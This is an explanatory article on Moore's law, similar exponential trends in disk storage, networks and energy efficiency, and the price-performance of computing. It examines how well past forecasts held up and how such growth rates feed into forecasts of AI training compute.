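# Moore's law, its analogues, and forecasts of computing power for AI

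## Moore's 1965 forecast and the terms used to describe computing trends

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economically made computer chip doubles at a steady interval. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Its components are transistors, which switch or amplify current, and, in early chips, also resistors and other parts. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to about two years in 1975. Other measures of computing, such as the density of disks and the amount of calculation a dollar buys, have also grown exponentially. AI forecasters use these trends to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have.

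### The 1965 article

In the mid-1960s the military was the main buyer of integrated circuits, and a chip cost more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a trade magazine article, Moore (1965) used the cost per component to argue that chips would become the cheaper way to build electronics.

A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a single defect can ruin a chip, and a chip with more components has more places where a defect can occur. The yield, or share of chips that work, therefore falls as the number of components rises, and the price of the working chips has to cover the scrapped ones. As a result, the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number of components.

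A simple model (not Moore's own) gives the shape of the curve. Let a chip cost C to make and hold N components, each of which works with probability s independently of the others. The yield is then s^N, and the cost per component on a working chip is

C / (N × s^N)

which is lowest at N = −1 / ln s. If 98% of components work, the minimum falls at about 50 components, at a cost of 0.055C each. With 10 components on the chip the cost is 0.12C each, and with 200 it is 0.28C. Raise s to 99.9% and the minimum moves out to about 1,000.

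Sceptics at the time used the same multiplication to argue against integrated circuits. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that manufacturers were getting yields of 10 to 20% on single transistors, and 0.2 to the eighth power gives a yield of almost zero for a circuit of eight. This argument wrongly assumes that transistors fail independently. Moore's 1965 article reports that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of single devices, which could not happen if failures were independent.

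Moore estimated that cost per component in 1965 was lowest for a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, so the best-value chip would cost roughly twice as much as in 1965 and hold twenty times as many components. A twentyfold increase in five years is slightly slower than doubling every year. Five more years at that pace would give 20,000 components in 1975, yet the article forecasts 65,000. The 65,000 figure comes from a separate graph, on which Moore plotted the component counts of five devices against the year on a base-2 logarithmic scale.

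Moore did not name the devices. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, used a handwritten note by Moore and a 1967 photograph to work out which Fairchild products they probably were. The component counts below come from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, and the last column is 2 raised to the number of years since 1959.

| Year | Probable device | Components | Doubling every year from 1959 |
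|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single planar transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Three-input logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Clocked flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |

The identification of the 1963 device is partly a guess. The photograph shows a 33-component chip in that position, and Laws suggests that the colleague who assembled the photograph could not find the right one. The date of the last point is also uncertain. The Computer History Museum's *1965* places all five points between 1959 and 1964, but Moore remembered the last as a 1965 laboratory device with about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet released.

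If the 1965 count is taken as 64 components, ten doublings give 64 × 1,024 = 65,536, or about 65,000. Moore then checked that such a chip was physically plausible. Existing techniques allowed 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to raising yields.

Moore's forecast was a thousandfold extrapolation from six years of data, and one of the five data points was not an integrated circuit. Moore did not claim much precision for it. He described the rate beyond the short term as "a bit more uncertain", and he later said in an interview with Gibbs (*Gordon E. Moore*, 1997) that precision had not mattered to his argument, which was about cheapness.

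### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had indeed doubled about every year, and he split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The area of dies (the pieces of silicon that each hold one circuit) had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32-fold. Together these give a factor of 640, out of a total of about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that used less of the surface for isolation and wiring and more for working parts.

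Larger dies contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 doublings in 16 years. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest design, a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed its cells almost as tightly as possible. Larger dies and finer lines alone account for 9.3 doublings over the 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness to half of the total for simplicity, which gives a doubling every two years.

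Moore predicted the new slope correctly, but the change came earlier than he expected. Intel was developing larger CCD memories, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for a few years and the slower rate to arrive by the end of the decade. The CCD memories then failed as products because radiation from their packaging erased stored bits, and the slope changed at once. In the same paper, Moore also wrote that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the dies, could be expected to keep growing as fast as dies had. A colleague at Intel calculated that this implied a 57-inch wafer in 2000. Even so, Moore was pleasantly surprised in 2006 that the industry had reached 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

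Moore's 1965 forecast for 1975 was too high by about a factor of two, a small error for a forecast of a thousandfold change. Going from 60 components to 32,000 takes nine doublings, and Moore had predicted ten. Intel's company history page, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, credits a 1975 memory chip with 65,536 transistors, which would make the forecast accurate to within one percent. Tuomi disputes this in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, and Moore's own paper supports him. The chip Moore cited for 1975 stored 16,384 bits and appears near 32,000 components on his graph, although his three factors multiply to 64,000. Intel soon withdrew that chip, and the company's first 64-kilobit memory came out in 1979.

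Tuomi also points out that Moore changed the quantity he was measuring between the two papers, which is the more serious complaint for a forecaster. In 1965 Moore described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. By 1979, on Tuomi's account, Moore was treating the curve as a limit, and most of the chips Intel had made in 1977 and 1978 were below it by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

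### Where the 18 months comes from

Most people quote a doubling period of 18 months, rather than one year or two. The figure was common even at Intel, where the host of a company conference in September 1997 introduced Moore with a story in which he settles on 18 months because he has caught 18 fish. Moore told Gibbs that same month that he had never said 18 months. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) attributes the number to David House, an Intel colleague who was estimating processor performance and judged that it rose somewhat faster than the number of components.

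According to Tuomi, House combined Moore's two-year doubling of transistor counts with the rise in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Over six years, doubling every two years multiplies the transistor count by 8, while doubling every 18 months multiplies performance by 16, so faster clocks had to supply the remaining factor of two. House's estimate was close to Moore's data for Intel processors from 1971 to the early 2000s, which show performance growing by about 50% a year, or doubling roughly every 20 months.

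The *Moore's Law* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, distinguishes House's claim from Moore's, but plenty of more technical writing does not. In *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner points out that a physics magazine printed a curve that doubled every 26 months above a caption that gave a factor of four every three years, which is again a doubling every 18 months.

### Four claims under one name

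People now use "Moore's law" for at least four claims: that the number of transistors on a chip doubles, that their density doubles, that their cost halves, and that processor speed doubles, each at a regular interval. Some definitions combine two of these. For example, Intel's *Press Kit* says the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

The four have changed at different rates. The count figure below comes from the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law*. The other three come from the 2003 talk, and the cost figure is calculated from the prices Moore gave there.

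| Quantity | Time to double | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the largest microprocessors | About 24 months | 1971–2010 |
| Density, from finer lines alone | 36 months, later 24 | Early chips to 2003 |
| Transistors per dollar | About 19 months | 35 years to about 2003 |
| Processor performance | About 20 months | 1971 to about 2003 |

People could easily confuse these trends while shrinking transistors drove them all, because one number could stand in for the rest. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, described chipmaking as a violation of Murphy's law, because a smaller transistor is also faster and uses less power. Smaller transistors were also cheaper. The industry had sold finished silicon for about a billion dollars an acre throughout Moore's career there, so doubling the number of transistors on a given area roughly halved the price of each. The link to speed weakened in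 the mid-2000s with the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors kept the power per unit of chip area constant.

Even before that, transistor count and speed could increase at different rates. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the version that followed a couple of months later had 19 million. Tuomi explains that the additional transistors were memory Intel had moved onto the chip. A plot of transistor counts shows more than a doubling within months, but this does not imply that the processor became two and a half times as fast.

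A forecaster who mixes up the claims will use the wrong doubling time, and the error compounds. Tuomi tested the claims on Intel's processors, starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months predicts about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000, and doubling every two years predicts 52 million. The actual figure, for the Pentium 4, was 42 million. Tuomi concludes from this and similar evidence that Moore's law was never valid. That seems too strong for the two-year version, whose prediction was only about a quarter too high after 29 years, but he is right that growth was uneven. Across Intel's whole range, he finds that transistor counts doubled every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months within the early Pentium families.

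Whether the law has ended also depends on which claim is meant. Fortune (2024) called it strictly speaking no longer valid because the number of transistors on a chip had stopped doubling every two years. The same article described chips designed for AI as another way to get more value from silicon. Both statements can be true. *Moore Evermore in Computer History* (2015), an investor's essay, points out that customers want computation and storage rather than transistors themselves. A forecast of AI needs to measure what customers buy, not the number of transistors.

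### Doubling times, orders of magnitude and FLOP

A quantity that grows at a constant rate from a starting value N₀ follows

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T) = N₀ × e^(gt) = N₀ × 10^(kt)

where t is the time in years. These are three ways of writing the same curve. T is the doubling time, g the continuous growth rate, and k the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) gained per year. They convert as follows:

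T = ln 2 / g = 0.301 / k

An annual growth rate of r corresponds to a continuous growth rate of g = ln(1 + r). Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, not 50%, because growth compounds. This is equivalent to 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

The cost figure in the table above comes from the 2003 talk, in which Moore said the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to two-tenths of a millionth of a dollar over 35 years. That is a factor of 5 million, or 6.7 OOMs. Dividing by 35 gives k = 0.19 OOM a year, and 0.301 / 0.19 gives a doubling time of about 1.6 years, or 19 months, for the number of transistors a dollar buys. When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 0.15 OOM a year and spending grows by 0.3, the computation bought grows by 0.45.

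AI forecasters count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Writers use "FLOPS" for both the amount and the speed, so readers have to check which is meant.

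Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and unlike most inputs to AI research, compute has a unit of measurement and a long record. AI forecasters care about computing trends because they can use a growth rate to turn a guess about how much compute a capability needs into a date. Suppose the largest training run today used 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and the capability needed 10^30, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap would close in under six years if compute grew fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year, but would take about 27 years to close if compute doubled every two years.

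## Similar trends in storage, networks and energy use

Other parts of computing have also improved exponentially for decades, including some that owe little to the number of transistors on a chip. Several of these trends have names modelled on Moore's law. The best documented is Kryder's law, which concerns the areal density of hard disks, or the number of bits stored per square inch of disk surface. Records of disk density go back to 1956, the engineer the law is named after published forecasts of it, and the physical reasons it slowed are known.

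### Three doubling times for Kryder's law

The name "Kryder's law", for the growth in hard disk density, comes from *Kryder's Law*, Chip Walter's August 2005 Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Walter reports that density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch on the first disk drive in 1956 to about 100 billion in 2005, a factor of 50 million. In the last 15 years of that period, it grew about a thousandfold, from roughly 100 million bits per square inch to 110 billion.

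These two figures imply different rates. A factor of 50 million is 25.6 doublings, so over 49 years density doubled every 1.9 years. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so over 15 years density doubled every 1.5 years.

Walter gives no doubling time for disks, but the article's figures imply that capacity doubled every 18 months in its best 15 years and more slowly over the full 49 years. That best rate only equals the 18-month doubling of processor speed, which the article's opening describes as "a snail's pace" next to the growth of disk capacity.

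People often quote Kryder's law as a doubling of storage density every 13 months, but that figure isn't in Walter's article. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) defines the law as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, without naming a source, and derives the 13 months from that. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) gives a third version, in which density more than doubles every two years.

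The table below shows how much the measured growth rate depends on the period chosen. The 1957–2015 figures come from the Computer History Museum's *2015*. The 2012 and 2024 figures come from two IBM surveys of storage products, *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) and Lauhoff (2025). The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from the gains.

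| Period | Gain in density | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 50,000-fold | 37% | 26 months |
| 1990–2005 | 1,000-fold | 58% | 18 months |
| 1956–2005 | 50 million-fold | 44% | 23 months |
| 10.5 years, dates not given | 1,000-fold | 93% | 13 months |
| 1957–2015 | 500 million-fold | 41% | 24 months |
| 2012–2024 | 2.4-fold | 8% | 9.5 years |

Measuring from around 1990 gives a fast rate because growth sped up just then. In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), IBM researchers Thompson and Best date the change to 1991, when growth rose to 60% a year. They attribute it to IBM's introduction of a more sensitive reading head, new competition from independent parts suppliers, and a shift towards small drives with shorter design cycles. They also suggest that IBM's decision to compete on technology rather than price contributed to the speed,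 and warn that the rate might be higher than a normal market would sustain.

Averaging over a very long period has the opposite problem, because a recent change barely affects the result. The museum correctly calculated that disk density grew about as fast as Moore's law between 1957 and 2015. But Fontana and colleagues put growth at only 7% a year between 2013 and 2016. Even five years without progress would have lowered the museum's average annual growth rate only from 41% to 37%.

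When the law failed also depends on the period used to set its rate. Network Computing reported in 2008 that density had grown by 30 to 40% a year over the previous three years, and concluded that the industry had come nowhere near Kryder's law. That is true if the law means doubling every 13 months, but growth of 30 to 40% was only a mild slowdown from the 44% a year that disks had averaged since 1956.

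### Kryder's forecasts and the slowdown

Kryder's forecasts included dates and numbers, so they are easier to test than the law itself. In the 2005 article he expected 400 or 500 gigabits (Gb, billions of bits) per square inch within four years and a terabit, or 1,000 Gb, in about six. In a talk the next year, *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006), he presented a year-by-year roadmap that assumed growth of 40% a year, from 133 Gb per square inch in 2006 to 14,000 in 2020. He also named the recording technology for each stage.

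Other forecasters later used lower rates. The analyst firm IHS expected 19% a year from 2011 to 2016, according to Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*. An industry consortium expected 30% a year up to 2025, which would give drives of 100 terabytes (TB), according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by '25* (2014). The outcomes below are from IBM's surveys, including Lauhoff and Decad (2024) for 2023.

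| Forecast | Made in | For | Forecast density (Gb per sq. in.) | Recorded density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | 2005 | 2009 | 400–500 | 530 |
| Kryder | 2006 | 2010 | 500 | 635 |
| Scientific American | 2005 | About 2011 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Kryder | 2006 | 2014 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Advanced Television | 2012 | 2016 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Kryder | 2006 | 2020 | 14,000 | 1,400 (in 2023) |
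| AIwire | 2014 | 2025 | 10,000 | About 1,800 (in 2024) |

Kryder's forecasts were slightly too low for the years up to 2010 but too high for later years, with the error growing to at least a factor of ten. Later forecasters had already seen growth slow down, yet even the one who assumed less than half of Kryder's rate overestimated growth.

Kryder's best-known forecast is from *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009), which compared disks with 13 possible successors. Kryder and Kim calculated that if density kept growing by about 40% a year, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40. A news report on the paper, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as more than 14 TB. In 2014 The Register found 2.5-inch drives with about 0.5 TB on each disk. Reaching the forecast 20 TB per disk by 2020 would have required growth of about 85%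 a year.

The price forecast was also far off. It predicted 40 terabytes for $40, or $1 per terabyte, while Lauhoff gives $16 per terabyte for disks in 2024. According to a chart by Preeti Gupta, a researcher in California, which The Register cites, disk storage in 2014 was already about seven times as expensive as it would have been if the pre-2010 trend had continued.

Kryder and Kim were right, however, that solid-state memory would struggle to compete with disks on cost per terabyte in 2020. Even in 2024, flash memory, the solid-state storage in phones and laptops, cost $75 per terabyte, nearly five times as much as disk. Their conclusion held because flash prices also fell more slowly than the industry had hoped. A forecast of which technology will be cheaper can be right despite an error in the growth rate if the error affects both technologies.

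Density and price slowed by different amounts. If the cost of a square inch of disk stays constant, density growth of α a year lowers the cost per bit by α/(1 + α) a year. Between 2008 and 2016, density grew by 14% a year, which should have lowered the cost per bit by 12% a year, but Fontana and colleagues found that it fell by 21% a year. One reason is that manufacturers put more disks, or platters, into each drive, from four in a 4 TB drive to seven or eight in a 10 TB drive. The platters share one case, one motor and one set of electronics. But a standard case has limited room, so manufacturers cannot keep adding platters for long.

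### Why small magnetic grains lose their data

A disk's recording layer consists of tiny magnetic grains, and each bit covers many of them. The boundary between two bits is ragged because the grains are arranged randomly, and with too few grains per bit the reading head cannot separate the signal from the noise. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. Thompson and Best point out that halving every dimension fits four times as many bits on the surface but leaves each grain with an eighth of its volume.

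A grain stays magnetised in one direction because an energy barrier stops it from flipping. The barrier is proportional to the grain's volume, while heat constantly jostles the grain. The average time before heat flips it, in the formula from Kryder's talk, is

τ = (1/f₀) × e^(KV / k_BT)

where K is the strength of the material's preference for one axis of magnetisation, V the grain's volume, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The remaining term, f₀, is the number of times per second that heat gives the grain a chance to flip.

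Because the volume is in the exponent, a grain's stability falls sharply as it shrinks. For illustration, if f₀ is a billion per second and the barrier KV is 60 times the thermal energy k_BT, the grain holds its state for about 3.6 billion years. If its volume is halved, the ratio drops to 30 and the grain holds its state for about three hours. Engineers call the resulting limit on shrinking grains the superparamagnetic limit.

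Manufacturers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but grains that resist heat are also harder to write to, and a head can produce only a limited magnetic field. In the mid-2000s the industry eased this constraint by adopting perpendicular recording, which magnetises the grains at right angles to the surface instead of along it and allows a stronger writing field. Kryder expected this technique to reach its limit at about 1,000 Gb per square inch around 2012. The IBM figures show density at 750 Gb per square inch in both 2011 and 2012, and at 1,000 in 2015.

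Forecasters knew about the limit well before the slowdown. Thompson and Best had predicted trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten, though they admitted that earlier attempts to name a limit had been "dismal failures". Earlier estimates had put the maximum at 2, 7 and 130 million bits per square inch, but drives in 2000 held nearly a hundred times the highest of these. Those estimates were mostly based on engineering difficulties that engineers later solved. Grain stability was a harder constraint, and Kryder's forecast for 2020 depended on a new recording method arriving in time to overcome it.

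### Heat-assisted drives in 2025 and 2026

The new method was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). The disk uses grains of an iron-platinum alloy, which stay stable at very small sizes but are too hard to write on at normal temperatures, so a laser in the head briefly heats the spot to be written. SMARTmania's *Kolik dat se ještě vejde na pevný disk?*, a Czech account of the technology, gives a temperature of about 430 °C in a spot a few tens of nanometres wide. The head's magnetic field can then set the magnetic direction of the heated grains, which becomes fixed when they cool a few billionths of a second later.

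Kryder's roadmap projected that HAMR drives would go on sale in 2014. DSHR's Blog (2013), the engineer David Rosenthal's blog on the economics of storage, reports that Seagate still projected 2014 the year before, while Western Digital projected 2016. Rosenthal noticed that such promises could slow progress. Shingled recording, in which tracks partly overlap, offered a smaller gain sooner, but it required software changes that would not be worth making if HAMR was only a year away.

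HAMR was in fact about ten years away. Seagate launched its 30 TB drives in January 2024 and began shipping them in volume to large cloud companies that quarter, according to Sports Video Group's *Seagate Unveils Mozaic 3+ 30TB Hard Drive Platform* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Seagate unveils 30TB HAMR HDDs for the masses* reported that they became widely available in 2025. In March 2026 Seagate (2026) announced that drives of up to 44 TB were in production with two of the largest cloud providers. A 44 TB drive has ten 3.5-inch platters of 4.4 TB each, so the industry reached the capacity that Kryder and Kim forecast for 2020 only by using larger platters and five times as many of them. According to SMARTmania, this model also shingles its tracks, so HAMR does not account for the whole gain in capacity.

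Western Digital was still not using HAMR in its 40 TB drive, due in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. In October 2026, Seagate told investors that it expected HAMR to make up half of its shipments of high-capacity data-centre drives by the end of the year. *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026), which reports on that call, also says that drives with 5 TB per platter should go to customers for testing by the end of 2027, and that Seagate had reached 8 TB per platter in the laboratory.

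The storage density achieved in a laboratory is a poor guide to what customers will soon be able to buy. *Seagate Storage Update* (Trantham, 2024) reports that Seagate demonstrated more than 5 TB per platter in December 2023. That density will therefore have taken about four years to get from the laboratory to customers' tests.

HAMR has made disk capacity grow faster, but still far more slowly than Kryder's rate. Trantham, of Seagate's research division, writes that capacity per platter took nine years to double with perpendicular recording. He forecast a rise from 2.4 TB per platter in 2023 to 5 TB in 2027, or about 20% a year. SMARTmania reports that Seagate expects customers to approve 100 TB drives around 2032. With ten platters per drive, capacity per platter would rise from 4.4 to 10 TB in six years, or about 15% a year. The consortium's 2014 roadmap forecast a 100 TB drive in 2025.

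The speed-up has already raised the average growth rate. Lauhoff and Decad put the growth of disk density at 6% a year for 2012 to 2023, which implies a doubling time of 12 years. Adding 2024 raised Lauhoff's figure to 8% and cut the doubling time to 9 years. Lauhoff (2026) gives about 11%.

### Energy, networks and cameras

Four other trends often appear alongside Moore's and Kryder's laws.

| Name | Measure | Claimed rate | Stated | Later record |
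|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law | Computations per kilowatt-hour | Doubles every 1.6 years | 2011 | Doubling every 2.6 years or so after 2000 |
| Nielsen's law | Connection speed of a high-end home user | Grows 50% a year (doubles every 21 months) | 1998 | Roughly kept to the line into the 2020s |
| Butters' law | Data carried by one optical fibre | Doubles every 9 months | About 2000 | Roughly 20% a year in commercial systems |
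| Hendy's law | Camera pixels per dollar | Exponential, with no standard doubling time | 1998 | No standard series to check it against |

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues based their estimate on how many calculations computers built between 1946 and 2009 could perform at full load per unit of electricity. Koomey later analysed the years after 2000 separately and found that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two and a half years because Dennard scaling was ending. The published average therefore included almost a decade of slower growth. This matters for planning data centres because, over ten years, doubling every 1.57 years multiplies efficiency by about 83, while doubling every 2.6 years multiplies it by 14.

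Koomey's law also describes a processor's energy efficiency at full load. Laptops and phones are idle most of the time, and designers have cut idle power by other means, so battery life can improve faster than full-load efficiency. Chips that train AI models run near full load for weeks, so full-load efficiency is the relevant measure for them.

Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, started from the speed of his own modem in 1984, 300 bits per second. He argued that bandwidth grew more slowly than computing power, so slow connections would keep limiting what web designers could do. Growth of 50% a year from his starting point gives about 2 gigabits per second in 2023, by which time some households could buy connections at least that fast. But Nielsen's law describes someone who always buys a fast connection. Average users are years behind, and a country's average speed also depends on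 where companies lay cable.

Butters' law, under which the capacity of optical fibre doubles every nine months, has the fastest rate of the four and lasted the shortest time. That is a factor of about 10,000 in a decade. Gerald Butters ran the optical networking business of Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. In the 1990s engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own data. Each added colour increased the capacity of fibre already in the ground, and capacity grew extremely fast for some years. As the usable colours filled up, engineers had to pack more data into each one. Noise and distortion in the glass limited how much they could add, and growth fell to a fraction of its earlier rate. The nine-month doubling time, like the thousandfold gain in disk density, comes from a period when a new technique was spreading.

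Barry Hendy of Kodak Australia plotted digital camera pixels per dollar and found roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Unlike density and bandwidth, this measure includes price. His measure became less useful when extra pixels stopped making ordinary photographs look better and phones replaced cheap cameras.

Computation per dollar, the measure closest to the needs of AI forecasters, has a longer and more disputed record of its own.

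### Measuring the function instead of the device

All the laws so far follow one kind of device, and devices reach limits. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to avoid this problem in *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress*. They asked what information technology does for its users and settled on three functions: storing information, transporting it and transforming it, which mainly means calculating. For each one they assembled more than a century of data and measured performance in units that apply to any device:

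- For storage, they used the amount of information held per unit of volume and per dollar.
- For transport, they used the speed of a link, and that speed relative to its cost and length.
- For transformation, they used calculations per second, and calculations per second per dollar.

A single curve for storage can then include punched cards, magnetic tape, disks and optical discs, and one for calculation can run from people with pencils to microprocessors. Koh and Magee found fairly continuous exponential progress in all three functions, whichever device was ahead at the time. The rates were mostly between about 20 and 40% a year, slower than the famous laws, because they average spurts and pauses over a hundred years. They concluded that functions give a more stable basis for long-range forecasts than devices do. However, the curve for a function can't be used to predict which device will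 supply the next gain, or when.

Ashish Sood and colleagues, by contrast, propose a "step and wait" (SAW) model, in which performance jumps, stays flat for a while, then jumps again. They report that it fits a wide range of technologies better than smooth curves such as Moore's and Kryder's laws, a finding discussed in DSHR's Blog's *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013). Both findings can be correct, since a series of jumps can look like a smooth curve over a long enough period. For forecasters, the length of the waits matters relative to the period being forecast. A ten-year wait barely shows on a curve that covers a century, but it can ruin a forecast for 2020 made in 2009.

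Storage since 2012 allows a rough test of the functional approach. In that year disks held 750 Gb per square inch and flash held 550. Flash makers then began to stack memory cells in layers, and by 2024 flash held about 18,000 Gb per square inch, while disks held 1,800. Disk density had grown 8% a year. The highest density available from either device had grown 24-fold in 12 years, or about 30% a year, which is well within Koh and Magee's range.

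The approach works less well for cost. Flash overtook disks on density but remained several times as expensive, so it did not replace them where price mattered most. The price of disk storage fell by only 14% a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with 21% a year from 2008 to 2016. DSHR's Blog (2026) notes that the relative prices of disk, flash and tape have changed very gradually since about 2010, much less than people had predicted.

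## Computing per dollar, from early machines to AI chips

Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, lets forecasters convert an AI developer's budget into a number of operations, so it matters more to AI forecasts than transistor counts or disk density. If a dollar buys 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, a billion dollars of chips running at half their top speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In five years, the same budget will buy four times as much computation if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, or nearly eight times as much if it doubles every 1.7 years.

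Researchers have published both of these doubling times for AI hardware, along with others from 1.5 to 5 years. The estimates differ largely because researchers measured different things. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes less work than one on 32-bit numbers. The top speed on a manufacturer's data sheet is higher than real programs reach. The price may be the list price at launch or a later resale price, and may or may not include the server around the chip. The average chip on sale, the best-value chip and the chips that AI developers actually buy can also improve at different rates.

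### From clerks to microprocessors

These problems are worst in comparisons over long periods, because the machines have almost nothing in common. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects speeds and prices for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computer power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

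Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared them by addition time and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula that also covers memory and the time taken to read data in and out. For later ones he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run on different machines. He then linked these measures into one index. One of the measures, devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec, can be applied to both a clerk and a computer:

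power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The top line estimates how much information the machine handles in one operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The clerk averages about 16 seconds per operation.

Linking measures in this way is risky because a small error at each link could compound over a trillionfold range. Nordhaus checked for this by having a Dell computer perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. Using these times, Moravec's formula rated the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person, while the linked index gave 410 billion. The two figures are close, though the check covers only arithmetic.

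Nordhaus calculated the price of computing power by spreading each machine's cost over its working hours and adding operating costs. He found that the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline after 1945. The table shows the growth rates from his regression as continuous rates, with the doubling times they imply.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, a year | Doubling time |
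|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Growth in computing per dollar before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the power of a skilled clerk. A statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The break coincides with the arrival of relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs, and it came about 15 years before the first point on Moore's graph. Computing per dollar was therefore doubling every 18 months or so before anyone made integrated circuits. The break is also hard to reconcile with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's century-long curve, which runs a single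 trend through the mechanical and electronic eras.

The early data are poor. Estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 pre-1940 technologies. The speed of an abacus, for example, depended on its user. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion worked about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% faster than hand calculation. Errors of this size could change the estimated pre-war growth rate, but they are far too small to have produced the break.

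Computing per dollar grew fast but unevenly after 1945. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's rate would have expected it to grow about ninefold by 1995, but it grew about 1,700-fold on Nordhaus's figures. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before 1985.

His rates are also much higher than the official ones. He found that the price of computing power fell by 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002, while the US government's price index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year from 1990 to 2004. One reason is that the price of a computer covers more than its processor. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 chip cost $218 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The other $591 paid for disks, ports, software and assembly, which were getting cheaper more slowly than processors. The choice between pricing the chip and pricing the whole machine also arises with AI hardware.

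### Slower growth in graphics chips

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared Nordhaus's work with three other collections of data in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The group concluded that computing per dollar had probably grown tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, equivalent to doubling every 14 months. Since the 1940s, it had grown tenfold about every five years when measured in instructions per second, but every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s.

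The agreement between the four collections is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them relied on Moravec's data. AI Impacts quotes growth of 55% a year since 1940 from a 2001 draft of Nordhaus's study, while the published version gives 45% a year since 1945. These rates are nearly the same, because the published figure is a continuous rate, equivalent to annual growth of 57%.

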